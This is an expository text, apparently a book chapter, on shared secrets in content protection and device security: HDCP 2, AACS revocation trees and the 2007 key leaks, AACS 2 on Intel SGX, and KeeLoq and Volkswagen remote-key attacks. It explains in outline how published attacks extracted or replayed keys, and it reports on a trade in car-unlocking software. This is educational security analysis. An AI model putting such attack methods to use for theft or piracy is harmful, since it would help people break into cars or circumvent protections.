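The authority published version 2.0, a successor to the broken protocol, in October 2008, two years before the master key appeared. Digital Content Protection LLC's *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2012) describes version 2.2, which uses standard cryptography, as Crosby and colleagues had recommended.

Each receiver now has its own private key, unrelated to other receivers' keys, and a certificate signed by the authority. The transmitter checks the signature and the revocation list, chooses a random 128-bit secret and encrypts it with the receiver's public key, so only that receiver can decrypt it. An attacker who extracts the private keys from forty televisions learns nothing about the key in any other, and so has to break into each device separately.

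All HDCP 2 devices still share one secret, a 128-bit number called the Global Constant. The authority gives it only to licensees, and the devices use it to encrypt and decrypt the video. Transmitters have no certificates and no other secret, so anyone who extracts the constant from one device can build an unlicensed player that televisions will accept. The harm is limited because copying a film requires a receiver, and a receiver still needs a certified private key. But the authority cannot revoke the constant without cutting off every device that uses it.

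Version 2.1 also had a design flaw, which the cryptographer Matthew Green described in *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (Cryptography Engineering, 2012). Public-key calculations are slow, so the two devices keep their 128-bit secret for the next time they connect. Because some televisions have no safe place to store it, the television encrypts the secret with an internal key and gives the result to the player to keep. It encrypts the secret by combining it with a mask, a string of bits computed from the internal key and a random number from the player. Applying the same mask again restores the secret.

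The attacker records one connection, including the player's random number and the encrypted secret. He then connects to the television himself, which he can do because it never checks the player's identity. He sends the recorded random number, so the television uses the same mask again, and then submits the recorded encrypted secret in place of a new one. The television encrypts it a second time, which removes the mask, and sends him the original secret. With that secret and the Global Constant, he could decrypt the recorded video. Martin Kaiser confirmed the problem on a Samsung television and a Galaxy S II phone.

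With this shared flaw, the attacker had to deal with each television separately, but he did not have to open any of them.

Green also showed how to defeat HDCP 2's check on distance. The player must receive an answer from the display within 7 milliseconds, which is meant to stop anyone from relaying a film over the internet to a distant display. The standard let slow televisions prepare their answer before the clock started, but the messages that set up this arrangement were unprotected. An attacker could alter them so that the player followed the arrangement and the television didn't. The television would then send him the complete answer, and he could take as long as he liked to bring it back before starting the clock. Alon Ziv, an engineer at the security company Discretix, had found this problem earlier.

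Green withdrew his article for about three weeks to give manufacturers time, and the authority issued version 2.2 in August 2012. In this version, the mask also depends on a random number from the television, so an attacker cannot make it repeat. The quick and slow versions of the distance check also produce different answers. These changes protect new devices, but version 2.2 devices must also work with those that follow 2.0 and 2.1, and the standard provides for converters between HDCP 2 and HDCP 1. If the rules allow a film through such a converter, it comes out protected only by HDCP 1, whose master key is public.

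Nobody can change that key without replacing every HDCP 1 device. According to the abstract of *The master key*, a talk given at 38C3 in December 2024, anyone could still use the key to make working keys for players and displays. Intel's *HDCP Demo Video* advertises ready-made HDCP designs for the company's own programmable chips. Lomb had broken the system on this kind of hardware.

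## AACS: revocable device keys on Blu-ray and HD DVD

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), the copy protection on Blu-ray discs, gives the industry a practical way to revoke leaked keys, which CSS lacked. It also protected HD DVD, a rival format that Toshiba abandoned in 2008. Intel, IBM, Microsoft, Panasonic, Sony, Toshiba, Disney and Warner Bros. wrote the specification, and their licensing authority, AACS LA, issues the keys.

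AACS uses AES, a standard cipher, with 128-bit keys. Nobody can try that many possible keys, which is how Demsky and others found keys for CSS. Each hardware player has its own set of keys, so the authority can stop any player from playing future discs while the rest keep working. The data needed to exclude players usually takes up only some tens of kilobytes on a disc.

AACS uses *broadcast encryption*, which means encrypting one message so that every device except a chosen set of revoked ones can read it. This is difficult for disc players because they are rarely online and keep no record of earlier discs, so a player has only its factory keys and the disc in its tray. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) described a method for such devices, and AACS adopted it.

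### A tree of eight players

Eight players, numbered 1 to 8, can form the bottom row of a tree. Above them are four pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8), then two halves (1–4 and 5–8), and the whole set at the top, for fifteen points in all.

A simple scheme gives every point its own key, and each player the keys on the path from the top down to its own position. Player 3 holds four keys: its own and those of pair 3–4, half 1–4 and the whole set. Every disc has a *media key*, which a player needs to decrypt the film. To shut out players 3 and 6, the authority encrypts the media key four times, using the keys of pair 1–2, player 4, player 5 and pair 7–8, none of which players 3 and 6 hold.

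The method in AACS, called *subset difference*, does the same with two encryptions. It has a key for every group of the form "everyone below this point, except everyone below that lower point". Players 1, 2 and 4 are half 1–4 without player 3, and players 5, 7 and 8 are half 5–8 without player 6, so the authority encrypts the media key once for each group. Revoking players 1 and 3 instead takes three encryptions, because the authority has to cover player 2, player 4 and half 5–8 separately.

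Each player belongs to many groups: 17 in a tree of eight, and about 16.8 million in a tree of four million. Storing all those keys would take about 270 megabytes, so a player calculates them from a much smaller number of stored *device keys*. For the groups within half 1–4, the calculation works like this:

1. The authority picks a random number for the half.
2. A one-way function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, turns this number into three others: a device key for pair 1–2, a device key for pair 3–4, and a *processing key*.
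3. The same function turns the device key of pair 3–4 into device keys for positions 3 and 4, and another processing key.
4. Applied to the device key of position 3, it gives the processing key for the group "half 1–4 without player 3". The authority uses this key to encrypt the media key.

Player 4 stores the device key of position 3, so it needs only the last step. Players 1 and 2 store the device key of pair 3–4 and calculate downwards from there. Player 3 stores the device keys of pair 1–2 and position 4, and cannot calculate the key of position 3 from either of them. Within each part of the tree that contains it, a player can calculate every key except those on its own path. The authority can therefore shut out player 3 by using a key that every other player can calculate.

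Player 6 has no device keys for half 1–4, because the authority picks a separate random number for each of the seven points with players below them. So players 3 and 6 cannot read the disc even if their owners combine their keys. Naor and colleagues proved that this holds for any set of revoked players if the underlying ciphers are sound. Opening about forty devices was enough to break HDCP, but AACS has no such threshold if the authority knows which players to revoke.

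### What the method costs

In the tree of eight, a player stores three device keys for the whole set, two for its half and one for its pair. It also has one key for discs on which nobody is revoked, which makes seven. For N players the total is

½(log₂N)² + ½log₂N + 1 keys.

This comes to 254 keys, or about 4 kilobytes, for 4.2 million players (N = 2²²) and 497 keys, or about 8 kilobytes, for 2.1 billion players (N = 2³¹).

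The disc needs at most 2r − 1 encrypted copies of the media key to shut out r players. The average is lower. Naor and colleagues calculated that it would not exceed 1.38r if the revoked players were scattered at random, and found 1.25r in simulations. The published specification, AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS)* (2012), gives 1.28r. The table compares three methods for 4.2 million players, of which 1,000 are revoked:

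| Method | Keys in each player | Encrypted copies on the disc | Space for the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy for each player | 1 | 4,193,304 | 67 MB |
| One key for each point of the tree | 23 | up to about 12,000 | up to about 190 kB |
| Subset difference | 254 | about 1,280 on average, at most 1,999 | about 20 kB on average, at most 32 kB |

AACS also stores a five-byte address with each copy, which brings the average to about 27 kB. Recordable DVDs and DVD-Audio discs already used an older revocation scheme. DVD-Audio set aside 3 MB for this data, enough for the older scheme to revoke about 10,000 players. Naor and colleagues estimated that theirs could revoke 250,000 in the same space. The number of encrypted copies depends on how the revoked players are spread across the tree. If they are all next to each other, as one manufacturer's players might be, a single copy can be enough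 to exclude thousands of them.

AACS has positions for 2³¹ devices, but *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'* (Finney, 2007), a post to a cryptography mailing list, explains that AACS applies the method only to the lowest 22 levels. This in effect creates 512 separate trees, each with room for about 4.2 million devices. One position in each tree belongs to no device and counts as revoked from the start, so players don't need the extra key for discs without revocations.

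### From the disc to the film

The encrypted copies, their addresses and some further records make up the *media key block*. AACS LA produces it, and the disc manufacturer puts it on the disc. A player goes through these steps:

1. It looks through the addresses for a group that includes it. If there is none, the authority has revoked it.
2. It finds the right stored device key and calculates down the tree to the group's processing key.
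3. It decrypts the media key and can check it against a test value in the block.
4. It combines the media key with the *volume ID*, a number specific to the film, and uses the result to unlock the *title key*, which decrypts the video.

On a computer, the disc drive reads the volume ID and passes it to the playback program only after the two have checked each other's certificates. The media key block also contains lists of revoked drives and programs for this check. The lists work only if the drive and the program consult them, whereas a revoked player cannot use any of the encrypted copies, whatever software it runs.

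### Title keys and the first processing key

In December 2006, a programmer who called himself muslix64 found a way to locate title keys while a software player was running. He released BackupHDDVD, a program that could decrypt an HD DVD with its title key, and other people started publishing keys. According to CITP Blog's *AACS* series, websites soon claimed to have title keys for about fifty HD DVD titles, roughly a third of those on sale at Amazon. The attackers had got them from WinDVD, and possibly from CyberLink's PowerDVD. Each title key opens only one film, so somebody had to buy every new release and extract its key.

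On 11 February 2007, a member of the Doom9 video forum called arnezami published a processing key that, CITP Blog reported, could apparently decrypt every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market. The key worked so widely because the authority had not yet revoked any real players, not because of a weakness in the mathematics. Each tree therefore needed only one encrypted copy of the media key, for every position except the unassigned one. Every disc used the same groups and therefore the same processing keys, so anyone who had one of those keys could get the media key from any disc.

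Accounts differ on how many players could calculate arnezami's key. In CITP Blog's *AACS* series, Felten wrote that every disc listed the same 512 processing keys, one for each tree, so about 0.2 per cent of all possible players could calculate this one. Finney thought that only one of the 512 trees was in use. Either way, the key opened every disc, because every disc had an entry for it. A user still needed the volume ID, but people had learned to read it by eavesdropping on the cable between the drive and the computer or altering the drive's firmware.

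Arnezami had taken the key from a software player. The specification allows a set of device keys to be unique to one device or shared by several. Finney reported that people generally believed every copy of a software player had the same set, while every hardware player had its own. A software company distributes identical copies and can easily send out a new version, so sharing keys seemed acceptable, even though the designers of AACS had built it to avoid shared secrets.

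*AACS Device Key Found* (henrypijames, 2007), posted on the news site Slashdot on 24 February, reported that a Doom9 member called ATARI Vampire had found the device key of WinDVD 8. Engadget's *AACS cracked again* called it a "sub device key", which suggests a key lower down the tree. Either way, it was a bigger loss than the processing key. A processing key works only as long as new discs use the same group, but a device key can produce the processing keys of every group whose key lies below it in the tree.

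### The authority revokes WinDVD and PowerDVD

On 6 April 2007, AACS LA announced that it had expired the keys of certain software players. It revoked the keys of both WinDVD and PowerDVD, although CyberLink had said that its program, PowerDVD, could not have played any part in the attacks. Users could download a free update with new keys. Michael Ayers, the authority's chairman, said that WinDVD's maker was also blocking access to the program's inner workings, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws* (2007). The revocation did not affect standalone players such as Toshiba's and Sony's. EFF, an American digital rights group, passed on a journalist's criticism that revocation was a blunt instrument because it affected everyone who used the two programs, whether or not they had copied a film.

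The revocation applied only to new discs, because the media key block is part of the disc and cannot be changed after manufacture. The leaked keys would always open the discs already in shops and homes. New discs could also add the old WinDVD's certificate to the list of revoked programs. A drive keeps the most recent list it has seen, so after reading one new disc it would refuse the old program even for an old film. CDRinfo's *AACS Under Attack* quoted Ayers on this, and Digital Trends' *Corel Mandates WinDVD Update* reported that Corel, which owned WinDVD, warned customers they would lose access to existing as well as future discs without the update. Customers who did not update could therefore be locked out of old discs that pirates could still open with the leaked keys.

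The drives were also a weak point. In the same month, hackers altered the firmware of Microsoft's Xbox 360 HD DVD drive so that it released volume IDs without checking the program's certificate. Commenters on CITP Blog's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) disagreed about how much this mattered. A drive that skips the check makes the list of revoked programs useless, but attackers still need a device key or processing key that works on new discs.

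While the discs with the new block were on their way, AACS LA sent legal demands to websites that had published the old processing key, and thousands of people responded by publishing it more widely. One commenter on CITP Blog pointed out that some sites had put the key in their web addresses, so AACS LA's notice to Google had to include it. Finney thought the legal campaign was out of proportion to a key that would soon be useless for new releases, and wondered whether its real purpose was to discourage people from publishing the next one.

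### The next processing key

The first discs with the new media key block were due in shops on Tuesday, 22 May, a hundred days after arnezami's post. Part of the delay came from the licence agreement, which required the authority to give manufacturers ninety days' notice before revoking their keys. Felten thought the software companies also needed time to restructure their programs, since attackers could otherwise have repeated the same analysis to get the new keys. He expected the attackers to need about three weeks.

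Customers who got the new discs a few days early confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked, according to Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Updated, Broken Again*. But before the discs' official release date, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sells copying software, released an update that could copy them. It had apparently extracted a key from another player and waited to use it until the AACS licensing authority had revoked all the public ones. On 23 May, somebody posted the processing key for the new discs' media key block in the comments of a Freedom to Tinker post.

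The authority could discover which player SlySoft had cracked by examining SlySoft's program, but it would then have to wait another ninety days. Freedom to Tinker estimated that, even with a better licence agreement, mastering and shipping discs would make each round last at least several weeks. Attackers could extract keys from several players at once and release them one at a time. CDRinfo reported that AACS LA had originally planned to replace software players' keys every 18 months. In *A Spotter's Guide to AACS Keys*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2007, Eckersley (2007) said that SlySoft was breaking media key blocks faster than the authority could update them.

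Separate keys cost a film pirate little, because he needs only one set that still works. If the authority issues a new block every ninety days and he must open a new player each time, he pays the per-device cost c about four times a year, or $20,000 in total at the illustrative prices used earlier.

An attacker can also discourage the authority from revoking a key that it has identified. Freedom to Tinker described an attacker who keeps a player's device keys secret and publishes only the title keys of some films. If the authority revokes the device keys, he has no more reason to hide them, and publishing them lets anyone decrypt every older disc. The authority may therefore prefer to lose a few films. Once he understands this, the attacker can publish title keys just slowly enough to avoid revocation.

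### Tracing a leaked key

To revoke a player, the authority has to know which one leaked. This was easy in 2007 because the attackers discussed their work on a public forum, but AACS also has ways to trace a leak from the keys or films that a pirate publishes.

Only some players can calculate a given processing key, so a published key narrows down which player it came from. Felten noted that the authority could have grouped players differently on different discs. Arnezami's key would then have opened fewer discs, and every further key from his player would have narrowed the search for it. Finney proposed putting each software player in a different group so that a published processing key would identify the program. He saw no solution if the key came from a hardware player whose group included most of the hardware players in use.

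A pirate might instead run a website that unlocks media key blocks for visitors without revealing its device keys. The authority can send the site a block that only half of all players can read. If the site returns the media key, the player whose keys leaked is in that half; otherwise it is in the other. Each further block halves the number of suspects, so if only one player's keys leaked and the site answers honestly, 31 blocks would be enough to find that player among 2.1 billion. The operator can make this harder by using several players' keys or refusing some requests. Naor and colleagues designed their tracing method to work even when a pirate combines keys from many players.

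The most elaborate method marks the film itself. The studio records a few short scenes, each about a second long, in several slightly different versions. Each player can decrypt only one version of each scene, depending on its *sequence keys*, another set of secrets. The differences, such as a twinkle in an actor's eye, are too small for a viewer to notice, but they survive conversion to another video format, so the authority can work out from a pirated copy which players could have produced it. In later AACS players, the media key block replaces sequence keys in this role by giving different groups of players different variants of the media key, numbered 0 to 1,023. One film can therefore narrow the suspects to about one player in 1,024 at best, and identifying one player among 2.1 billion takes at least four films.

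Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005) gave a similar figure, four to six films, for the settings AACS had suggested. It also described how a pirate could avoid detection by buying a new player every few films, combining the keys of several players, or cutting the marked scenes, since a film missing 10 to 30 seconds is still worth watching. Eckersley added that a large group of pirates might be able to combine their versions so that the evidence pointed to an innocent customer.

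The industry had been slow to use any of this. In February 2007, Felten had not seen any discs with sequence keys and called the omission a mystery. One commenter suggested the studios were still struggling to get discs to market and had kept to the safest features. Another said there was nothing to trace, since everyone knew which two programs the hackers were using.

### Keeping hardware keys out of computers

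AACS also limits what an attacker gains from opening a hardware player. A hardware player whose maker does not regularly renew its keys has to use *key conversion data*. Its device keys produce only an intermediate value, which the player combines with the key conversion data to get the media key. The player reads this data from the disc separately from the media key block. Eckersley reported that computer drives did not read it and perhaps could not. A copying program that uses keys extracted from such a player will therefore normally lack the data it needs to compute the media key.

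A software player's keys are easy to extract, but its maker can replace them through an update. A hardware player's keys are hard to replace, but they are of little use on a computer without each disc's key conversion data. AACS therefore depends on keeping that data out of computers, and Eckersley thought that a large database of extracted key conversion data would break it permanently. The same could happen if an attacker found a hardware player that does not use the data, because he could extract new keys from other players of that model whenever the old ones were revoked.

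In May 2005, about a year and a half before the first attacks, Independent Security Evaluators warned that AACS had no good defence against an attack that could be repeated on every player of a model, even though each player had its own keys. The authority could revoke the players one by one and fall behind, or revoke the whole model, including the players of honest customers. The firm favoured a supplement, Self-Protecting Digital Content, in which each disc contains a small program that runs on the player and can look for signs of tampering, repair the player's firmware or refuse to play the film on a compromised model. A studio can write a new program for every release. Blu-ray adopted this approach under the name BD+, as an optional layer on top of AACS. The firm claimed only that it would delay copying during the first weeks after a release, when piracy costs the studios most.

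### AACS 2 and Ultra HD Blu-ray

Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K format released in 2016, uses a new version, AACS 2. AACS LA publishes the specification of the first version but gives the second only to licensees, so for years outsiders could not examine it. On a computer, a licensed player such as CyberLink's PowerDVD had to keep its keys inside Intel SGX. This feature of some Intel processors runs code in an enclave, a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner should be unable to read. The processor can also produce an attestation of which code is running in the enclave, which CyberLink's server can check before sending any keys. This was meant to prevent a repeat of 2007, when hackers read the keys out of a player's memory.

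In 2022, SGX.Fail described how researchers used an attestation key from an unpatched computer to obtain PowerDVD's AACS 2 keys. Side-channel attacks had already extracted the keys that processors use to sign attestations. Intel had issued fixes, but many computer owners did not install them, and CyberLink accepted unpatched machines rather than lock out its customers. At the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2023, Adam Batori, one of the researchers, explained how AACS 2 works and played an Ultra HD disc with unofficial software. Intel began dropping SGX from its newer desktop and laptop processors in 2021, so computers with those processors cannot play these discs with PowerDVD. Standalone players still work. Unlicensed programs such as MakeMKV can also copy Ultra HD discs, using particular drives whose firmware lets them bypass the check on the program's certificate.

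## Car remotes: KeeLoq and Volkswagen

AACS could shut out a leaked key because every new disc brought the players fresh data. Remote controls for cars and garage doors have usually had no similar way to receive updates. A remote sends a short radio message, a receiver in the car or garage checks it before opening, and the manufacturer can rarely change either device after the sale. Researchers have extracted shared secrets from two widely used systems, KeeLoq and the Volkswagen Group's remotes.

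### Rolling codes

The first car remotes sent the same code every time, so a thief could record it and play it back. *Lock It and Still Lose It* (Garcia, Oswald and colleagues, 2016) describes a Mercedes from around 2000 that still worked this way. Later remotes send a *rolling code*. The remote keeps a counter, adds one at every press and sends the new value encrypted. The receiver decrypts the message and unlocks the car only if the counter is higher than the last one it accepted, so a recording becomes useless once the receiver has accepted the original.

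The receiver also has to allow for presses it missed, for instance because a child played with the remote indoors. *KeeLoq and Side-Channel Analysis* (Paar, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2009) describes how KeeLoq, a rolling-code system with chips from the American company Microchip, does this. If the receiver last accepted the value 1,000, then at the recommended settings it opens at once for any value from 1,001 to 1,016. If the remote is further ahead, by up to about 32,000 presses, the receiver opens only after two presses with consecutive values. It ignores all other values, including old ones.

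A thief without the encryption key can still cheat such a system once. He jams the radio signal while recording it, so he has a code that the car has never received. But the code expires as soon as a newer one from the owner reaches the car, and he usually cannot turn a recorded "lock" into an "unlock". He needs the key that encrypts the counter to open the car whenever he likes.

### KeeLoq's manufacturer key

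KeeLoq uses symmetric encryption, so the remote and the receiver need the same 64-bit key. Each remote has its own. The receiver also has to work with remotes that the owner buys later, perhaps years after the installation. The remote therefore sends its serial number unencrypted with every message, and the receiver calculates the remote's key from it:

device key = f(manufacturer key, serial number).

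The function f is KeeLoq's own decryption routine, and the manufacturer key is the same in all of a company's receivers. To add a remote, the owner switches the receiver to a learning mode and presses the remote's button. The shared key lets any receiver work with any remote of the same brand, but it also puts a master key in every customer's garage, for much the same reason that shop terminals in the 1990s held secrets covering every customer's card.

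Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues extracted both kinds of key by measuring power consumption, as they reported in *On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World* (CRYPTO 2008). The cipher runs for 528 steps. Each step shifts a 32-bit register by one place and adds a new bit, which depends on one bit of the key. The chip draws more power when more bits of the register change. The researchers recorded its power consumption during several encryptions, and each recording is called a *power trace*.

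They then guessed a few bits of the key at a time, such as six bits, which have 64 possible values. For each guess, they calculated how many bits of the register should have changed in each encryption, and kept the guesses that best matched the traces. They repeated this for the next few bits until they had all 64 bits of the key. A wrong guess spoiled the predictions that followed, so they noticed their mistakes and could go back.

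About ten traces were enough to recover a remote's key within minutes. Paar and colleagues, from the same group, needed six in the best case and no more than 30 for chips in a smaller package that gave a weaker signal. A slow oscilloscope also worked if they took 60 traces.

The receiver was harder to attack because it decrypted in software on an ordinary microcontroller. The decryption time seems to have varied with the data, so the traces were misaligned. Recovering the first few bits of the manufacturer key took about 1,000 traces, and recovering the whole key took about 10,000. By 2009 the group needed only one trace. Microchip's program for the receiver had appeared on the internet, and it showed that the time for a table lookup depended on the data. A single trace contained enough of these timing differences to reveal the key.

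Paar and colleagues thought that a program with a constant running time would stop the single-trace attack. They also stressed that most of their findings applied to any symmetric cipher on a chip without side-channel protection. A stronger cipher than KeeLoq would therefore not have kept the manufacturer key safe.

### A master key in the field

An attacker who has the manufacturer key no longer needs to hold each victim's remote for a few minutes to measure it. Eisenbarth and colleagues showed that, after extracting the manufacturer key once, they could copy a remote from a distance by overhearing at most two of its messages. The attacker reads the serial number from a message, uses the manufacturer key to derive the remote's own key from it, and decrypts the counter with that key. Once specialists had extracted the manufacturer key, someone with no technical skill could do the overhearing.

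In the cost model, the fixed cost F is then an oscilloscope, one receiver from a shop and the time to measure it. The per-device cost c falls because the attacker only has to stand within radio range of a remote instead of borrowing it. Giving each remote a different key hardly hinders this attacker, because each remote broadcasts the only part of the calculation that is specific to it. If a device in the field can derive the keys from a master key, the system still depends on a secret shared by every device that holds the master key.

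Attackers needed the keys of forty or more devices to reconstruct HDCP's master key, but only one receiver to recover a KeeLoq manufacturer key. The damage was narrower, though, because each manufacturer key covers only one company's products. Garcia and colleagues also found that KeeLoq, often described as a standard for cars, was used mostly for garage doors.

Car manufacturers made the same mistake in immobilisers, which stop the engine from starting unless a chip in the key answers a random number from the car correctly. Wouters, Van den Herrewegen and colleagues (2020), in *Dismantling DST80-based Immobiliser Systems*, studied immobilisers that use an 80-bit cipher from Texas Instruments. Toyota calculated each key from three constants and the chip's serial number, which anyone with a suitable reader can obtain. The researchers found the method in the firmware of Toyota's control units,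 after briefly cutting the voltage at the right moment to disable the read protection. Units from a 2011 Auris and a 2014 Hilux contained the same firmware. In Kia and Hyundai's ten-byte keys, only three bytes were unpredictable, which left 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible keys. A computer can try them all in seconds.

A manufacturer can keep the master key in a guarded building and load each receiver only with the keys of its own remotes. An attacker who takes apart a receiver can then open only that one door. But a customer who loses a remote has to go through the manufacturer or a dealer with access to the master key to replace it, instead of pressing two buttons in the garage.

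### Volkswagen's global keys

The Volkswagen Group used shared keys, rather than a separate key for each remote, in the systems that Garcia and colleagues broke. The researchers, from the University of Birmingham and the German security firm Kasper & Oswald, were curious about their own cars and about reports of unexplained thefts from locked cars. Using equipment that cost as little as $40, they recorded signals from Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Škoda remotes, identified at least seven schemes and analysed the four that covered the most vehicles.

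Some of the remotes contained chips that the researchers could not identify, and the program in an older type was fixed in the chip's wiring. So they bought the control units that receive the remote's signal in the car. These use microcontrollers with documented programming interfaces, and standard automotive tools could copy the firmware, which contained the ciphers and the keys.

| Scheme | Approximate model years | How the remote protects its message | Secret |
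|---|---|---|---|
| VW-1 | until 2005 | fixed rules for mixing the data | no key, only the method |
| VW-2 | from 2004 | AUT64 cipher | one worldwide key |
| VW-3 | from 2006 | AUT64 cipher | a second worldwide key |
| VW-4 | 2009 to 2016 | XTEA cipher | a third worldwide key |

Volkswagen stored the same key in every remote and control unit of a generation, which amounted to millions of copies. Garcia and colleagues call these shared keys master keys, although Volkswagen did not derive other keys from them.

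The ciphers had improved over the years. VW-1 had no real cipher, so anyone who learned the rules could calculate the next code. AUT64 has an effective key length of about 92 bits, too long to find by brute force. XTEA has a 128-bit key, and the best published attack on it was theoretical. Unlike CSS, VW-4 combined its shared key with a sound cipher, but it still failed as completely as VW-1.

The weakness is in how the car recognises a remote. The encrypted part of each message contains the remote's identification number, the counter and the button pressed. The car decrypts it with the global key, then checks that the number is on its list of known remotes and that the counter is within the permitted range. Neither check uses a secret specific to that car, and the car even decrypts messages from other people's remotes. Anyone with the global key can therefore intercept the signal from one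 button press, read the number and counter, and produce valid messages from then on. The researchers could lock and unlock cars this way as often as they liked, including a model year 2016 Audi Q3. Remotes for the American market were also vulnerable, as were some Ford Galaxy cars, which share their technology with the Volkswagen Sharan.

The number of cars affected is less certain than the headlines suggested. The Volkswagen Group sold almost 100 million cars from 2002 to 2015, and Garcia and colleagues had "strong indications" that the vast majority were vulnerable. They tested a few dozen models at most and did not examine the luxury brands or three newer or less common schemes. Wheels24's *Global car security risk* (2016) nevertheless reported the sales total as the number of cars with the flaw, about 100 million.

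A thief with the cryptographic key needed only a short time near the car. The researchers put the eavesdropping range at up to 100 metres, and pointed out that a hidden receiver could record the signals of every remote used in a car park overnight. The theft would leave no scratches, and the only clue might be the owner's remote, whose counter falls behind the car's when someone else sends valid codes. After one forged signal the remote works again at the second press, but after two or more, many cars block it until the owner resynchronises it. Garcia and colleagues suggested that insurers treat such failures as a sign of a break-in and be slower to assume fraud when belongings disappear from a locked car. They did not know whether criminals were already using the method.

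The attack opens the doors, but a thief would also have to defeat the immobiliser to start the engine, because Volkswagen keeps it separate from the remote lock. Researchers had broken many immobilisers by 2016, and in 2018 they broke some that use AUT64, the cipher in VW-2 and VW-3. In *Dismantling the AUT64 Automotive Cipher*, Hicks, Garcia and Oswald (2018) found that one major vendor's implementation gave each car maker only sixteen possible values for one part of the key, and used a single value for a whole family of vehicles. It calculated another 32 bits of the key from the chip's identification number, using the same function for all of a maker's cars.

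### Separate keys with a weak cipher

Garcia and colleagues examined a second type of remote, which manufacturers including Alfa Romeo, Ford, Opel, Peugeot and Renault built around chips from the Dutch company NXP. These manufacturers do not seem to have used a global key, but the chips relied on Hitag2, a cipher with a 48-bit key and known weaknesses. The researchers found a faster way to exploit those weaknesses. They recovered the key of one remote from four to eight overheard button presses in less than ten minutes on a laptop.

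The cars share this flaw but have separate keys, so a thief has to repeat the work for each one. He also has to wait for the owner to press the button several times, while a Volkswagen owner needs to press it only once. Separate keys therefore added only some minutes of waiting and computing to c, the effort per device. NXP had warned its customers about the cipher in 2012 and already sold chips that used AES instead, but the researchers could still open a Fiat Punto, a Ford Ka and an Opel Combo from 2016.

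### What Volkswagen and the owners could do

Volkswagen could not revoke the global key, because owners' own remotes used it too. To fix the problem, the company would have had to update or replace the control unit and the remotes of every affected car. Garcia and colleagues thought this unlikely in the short term, given the cost and the testing that car parts have to pass.

The researchers told owners to stop using the remote, lock the door with the mechanical key, and leave no valuables in the car. The usual advice is to watch for the flashing lights that confirm the car has locked. This protects against jamming but not against someone who records the signal to unlock the car later. The researchers acknowledged that their own advice was impractical. On many cars, the alarm goes off some time after the owner opens the door with the mechanical key, unless the original key also disarms the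 immobiliser.

The researchers had contacted Volkswagen in November 2015 and met the company and one of its suppliers in February 2016, six months before they published. They agreed to leave out the keys, the part numbers of the control units and details of how they read the firmware. This could only delay others from finding the keys, because anyone could buy the same control units and repeat the work.

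Volkswagen's public statement, which Wheels24 printed in full, contrasted cars "up to 15 years old" with current models such as the Golf, Tiguan, Touran and Passat, which it said were unaffected. This made the problem sound limited to old cars. Insurance Journal's *VW's Keyless Entry Systems Vulnerable to Hacking* (2016) quoted Garcia as saying that some models still on sale were vulnerable, and noted that the company did not comment on models outside its list. Volkswagen also told the researchers that its latest generation used individual keys, which they reported without testing. KeeLoq remotes also had individual keys, so the improvement depends on whether the new cars can calculate the keys of remotes other than their own.

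Within a few years, at least one manufacturer could repair a remote after the sale. When Wouters and colleagues found that they could weaken the 80-bit key in Tesla's Model S remotes to about 41 bits, Tesla sent out a software update that let owners fix the remote themselves. Newer Volkswagens also receive updates, but according to Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation*, the company took 18 months to start sending out fixes for flaws in the electric ID.4's Bluetooth connection, which did not involve the remote.

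### The trade in unlocking software

In August 2025, 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Trade of ‘Flipper Zero’ Tech to Break into Cars* reported that hackers were selling software that unlocks cars with the Flipper Zero, a pocket-sized radio gadget popular with hobbyists. The sellers said it worked on Volkswagen, Audi, Ford, Subaru, Hyundai, Kia and other brands, and that manufacturers had no easy fix. They had a financial interest in these claims, but the news outlet Straight Arrow News said it had tested the tool successfully on a car. The Flipper Zero cost $199, according to The Drive.

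Jalopnik's *Hackers Can Use The Flipper Zero To Unlock Cars* explained that the software intercepts one genuine signal and calculates the next codes, which can leave the owner's remote out of sync with the car. Garcia and colleagues had described the same effects for Volkswagen nine years earlier. The software may well contain the global keys, though for other brands it may rely on leaked code or a weak algorithm. Jalopnik blamed the manufacturers' codes rather than the Flipper Zero, since any small computer with a suitable antenna could do the same.

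The software sold for $600 to $1,000, according to TechRadar's *Your car could be at risk*, and it could open cars but not start them. The price limited how many people used it for a while. By the time 404 Media published its report, other hackers were already removing the software's copy protection so that anyone could use it for free.

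## Firmware keys in Philips Hue lamps and the PlayStation 3

Volkswagen could not easily repair its remotes because it had no simple way to send them new software. Lamps, games consoles and many other devices can receive updates, so their makers can fix mistakes after the sale. But an attacker who installs his own software on a device controls it completely, so the device has to check that an update comes from its maker, and that check depends on a secret. Philips stored the secret in every Hue lamp, and researchers extracted it from there. Sony kept the secret for the PlayStation 3 out of the consoles, but hackers were able to calculate it.

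### Two ways to check an update

In a symmetric check, the maker and the device hold the same key. The maker calculates a short check value from the update and the key, and sends it with the update. The device repeats the calculation with its copy of the key and installs the update only if the two values match. The check is quick and runs on very cheap chips. But, as with the shop terminals of the 1990s, a device that can check a value can also forge one, so anyone who extracts a shared key can write software that every device with that key will accept. A maker could give each device its own key, but would have to keep a database of all the keys and calculate a separate check value for every device.

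To sign an update, the maker reduces it to a *hash*, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with its private key. The device needs only the public key to check the signature. A maker loses this advantage if it also puts the private key in every device, as Siemens did with a family of industrial controllers.

Many makers also encrypt their updates, often with one decryption key for a whole product family, so the devices may share a secret even if the maker signs its updates. If the maker uses separate keys for encryption and signing, a leaked decryption key exposes the code but does not let anyone forge an update.

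### One key for every Hue lamp

People control Philips Hue lamps from a phone, through a small box called a bridge that passes commands to the lamps over ZigBee, a low-power radio standard. Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues reported in *IoT Goes Nuclear* that Philips used one global key to both encrypt and authenticate the lamps' firmware. Philips used AES-CCM, a standard method that does both with a single symmetric key.

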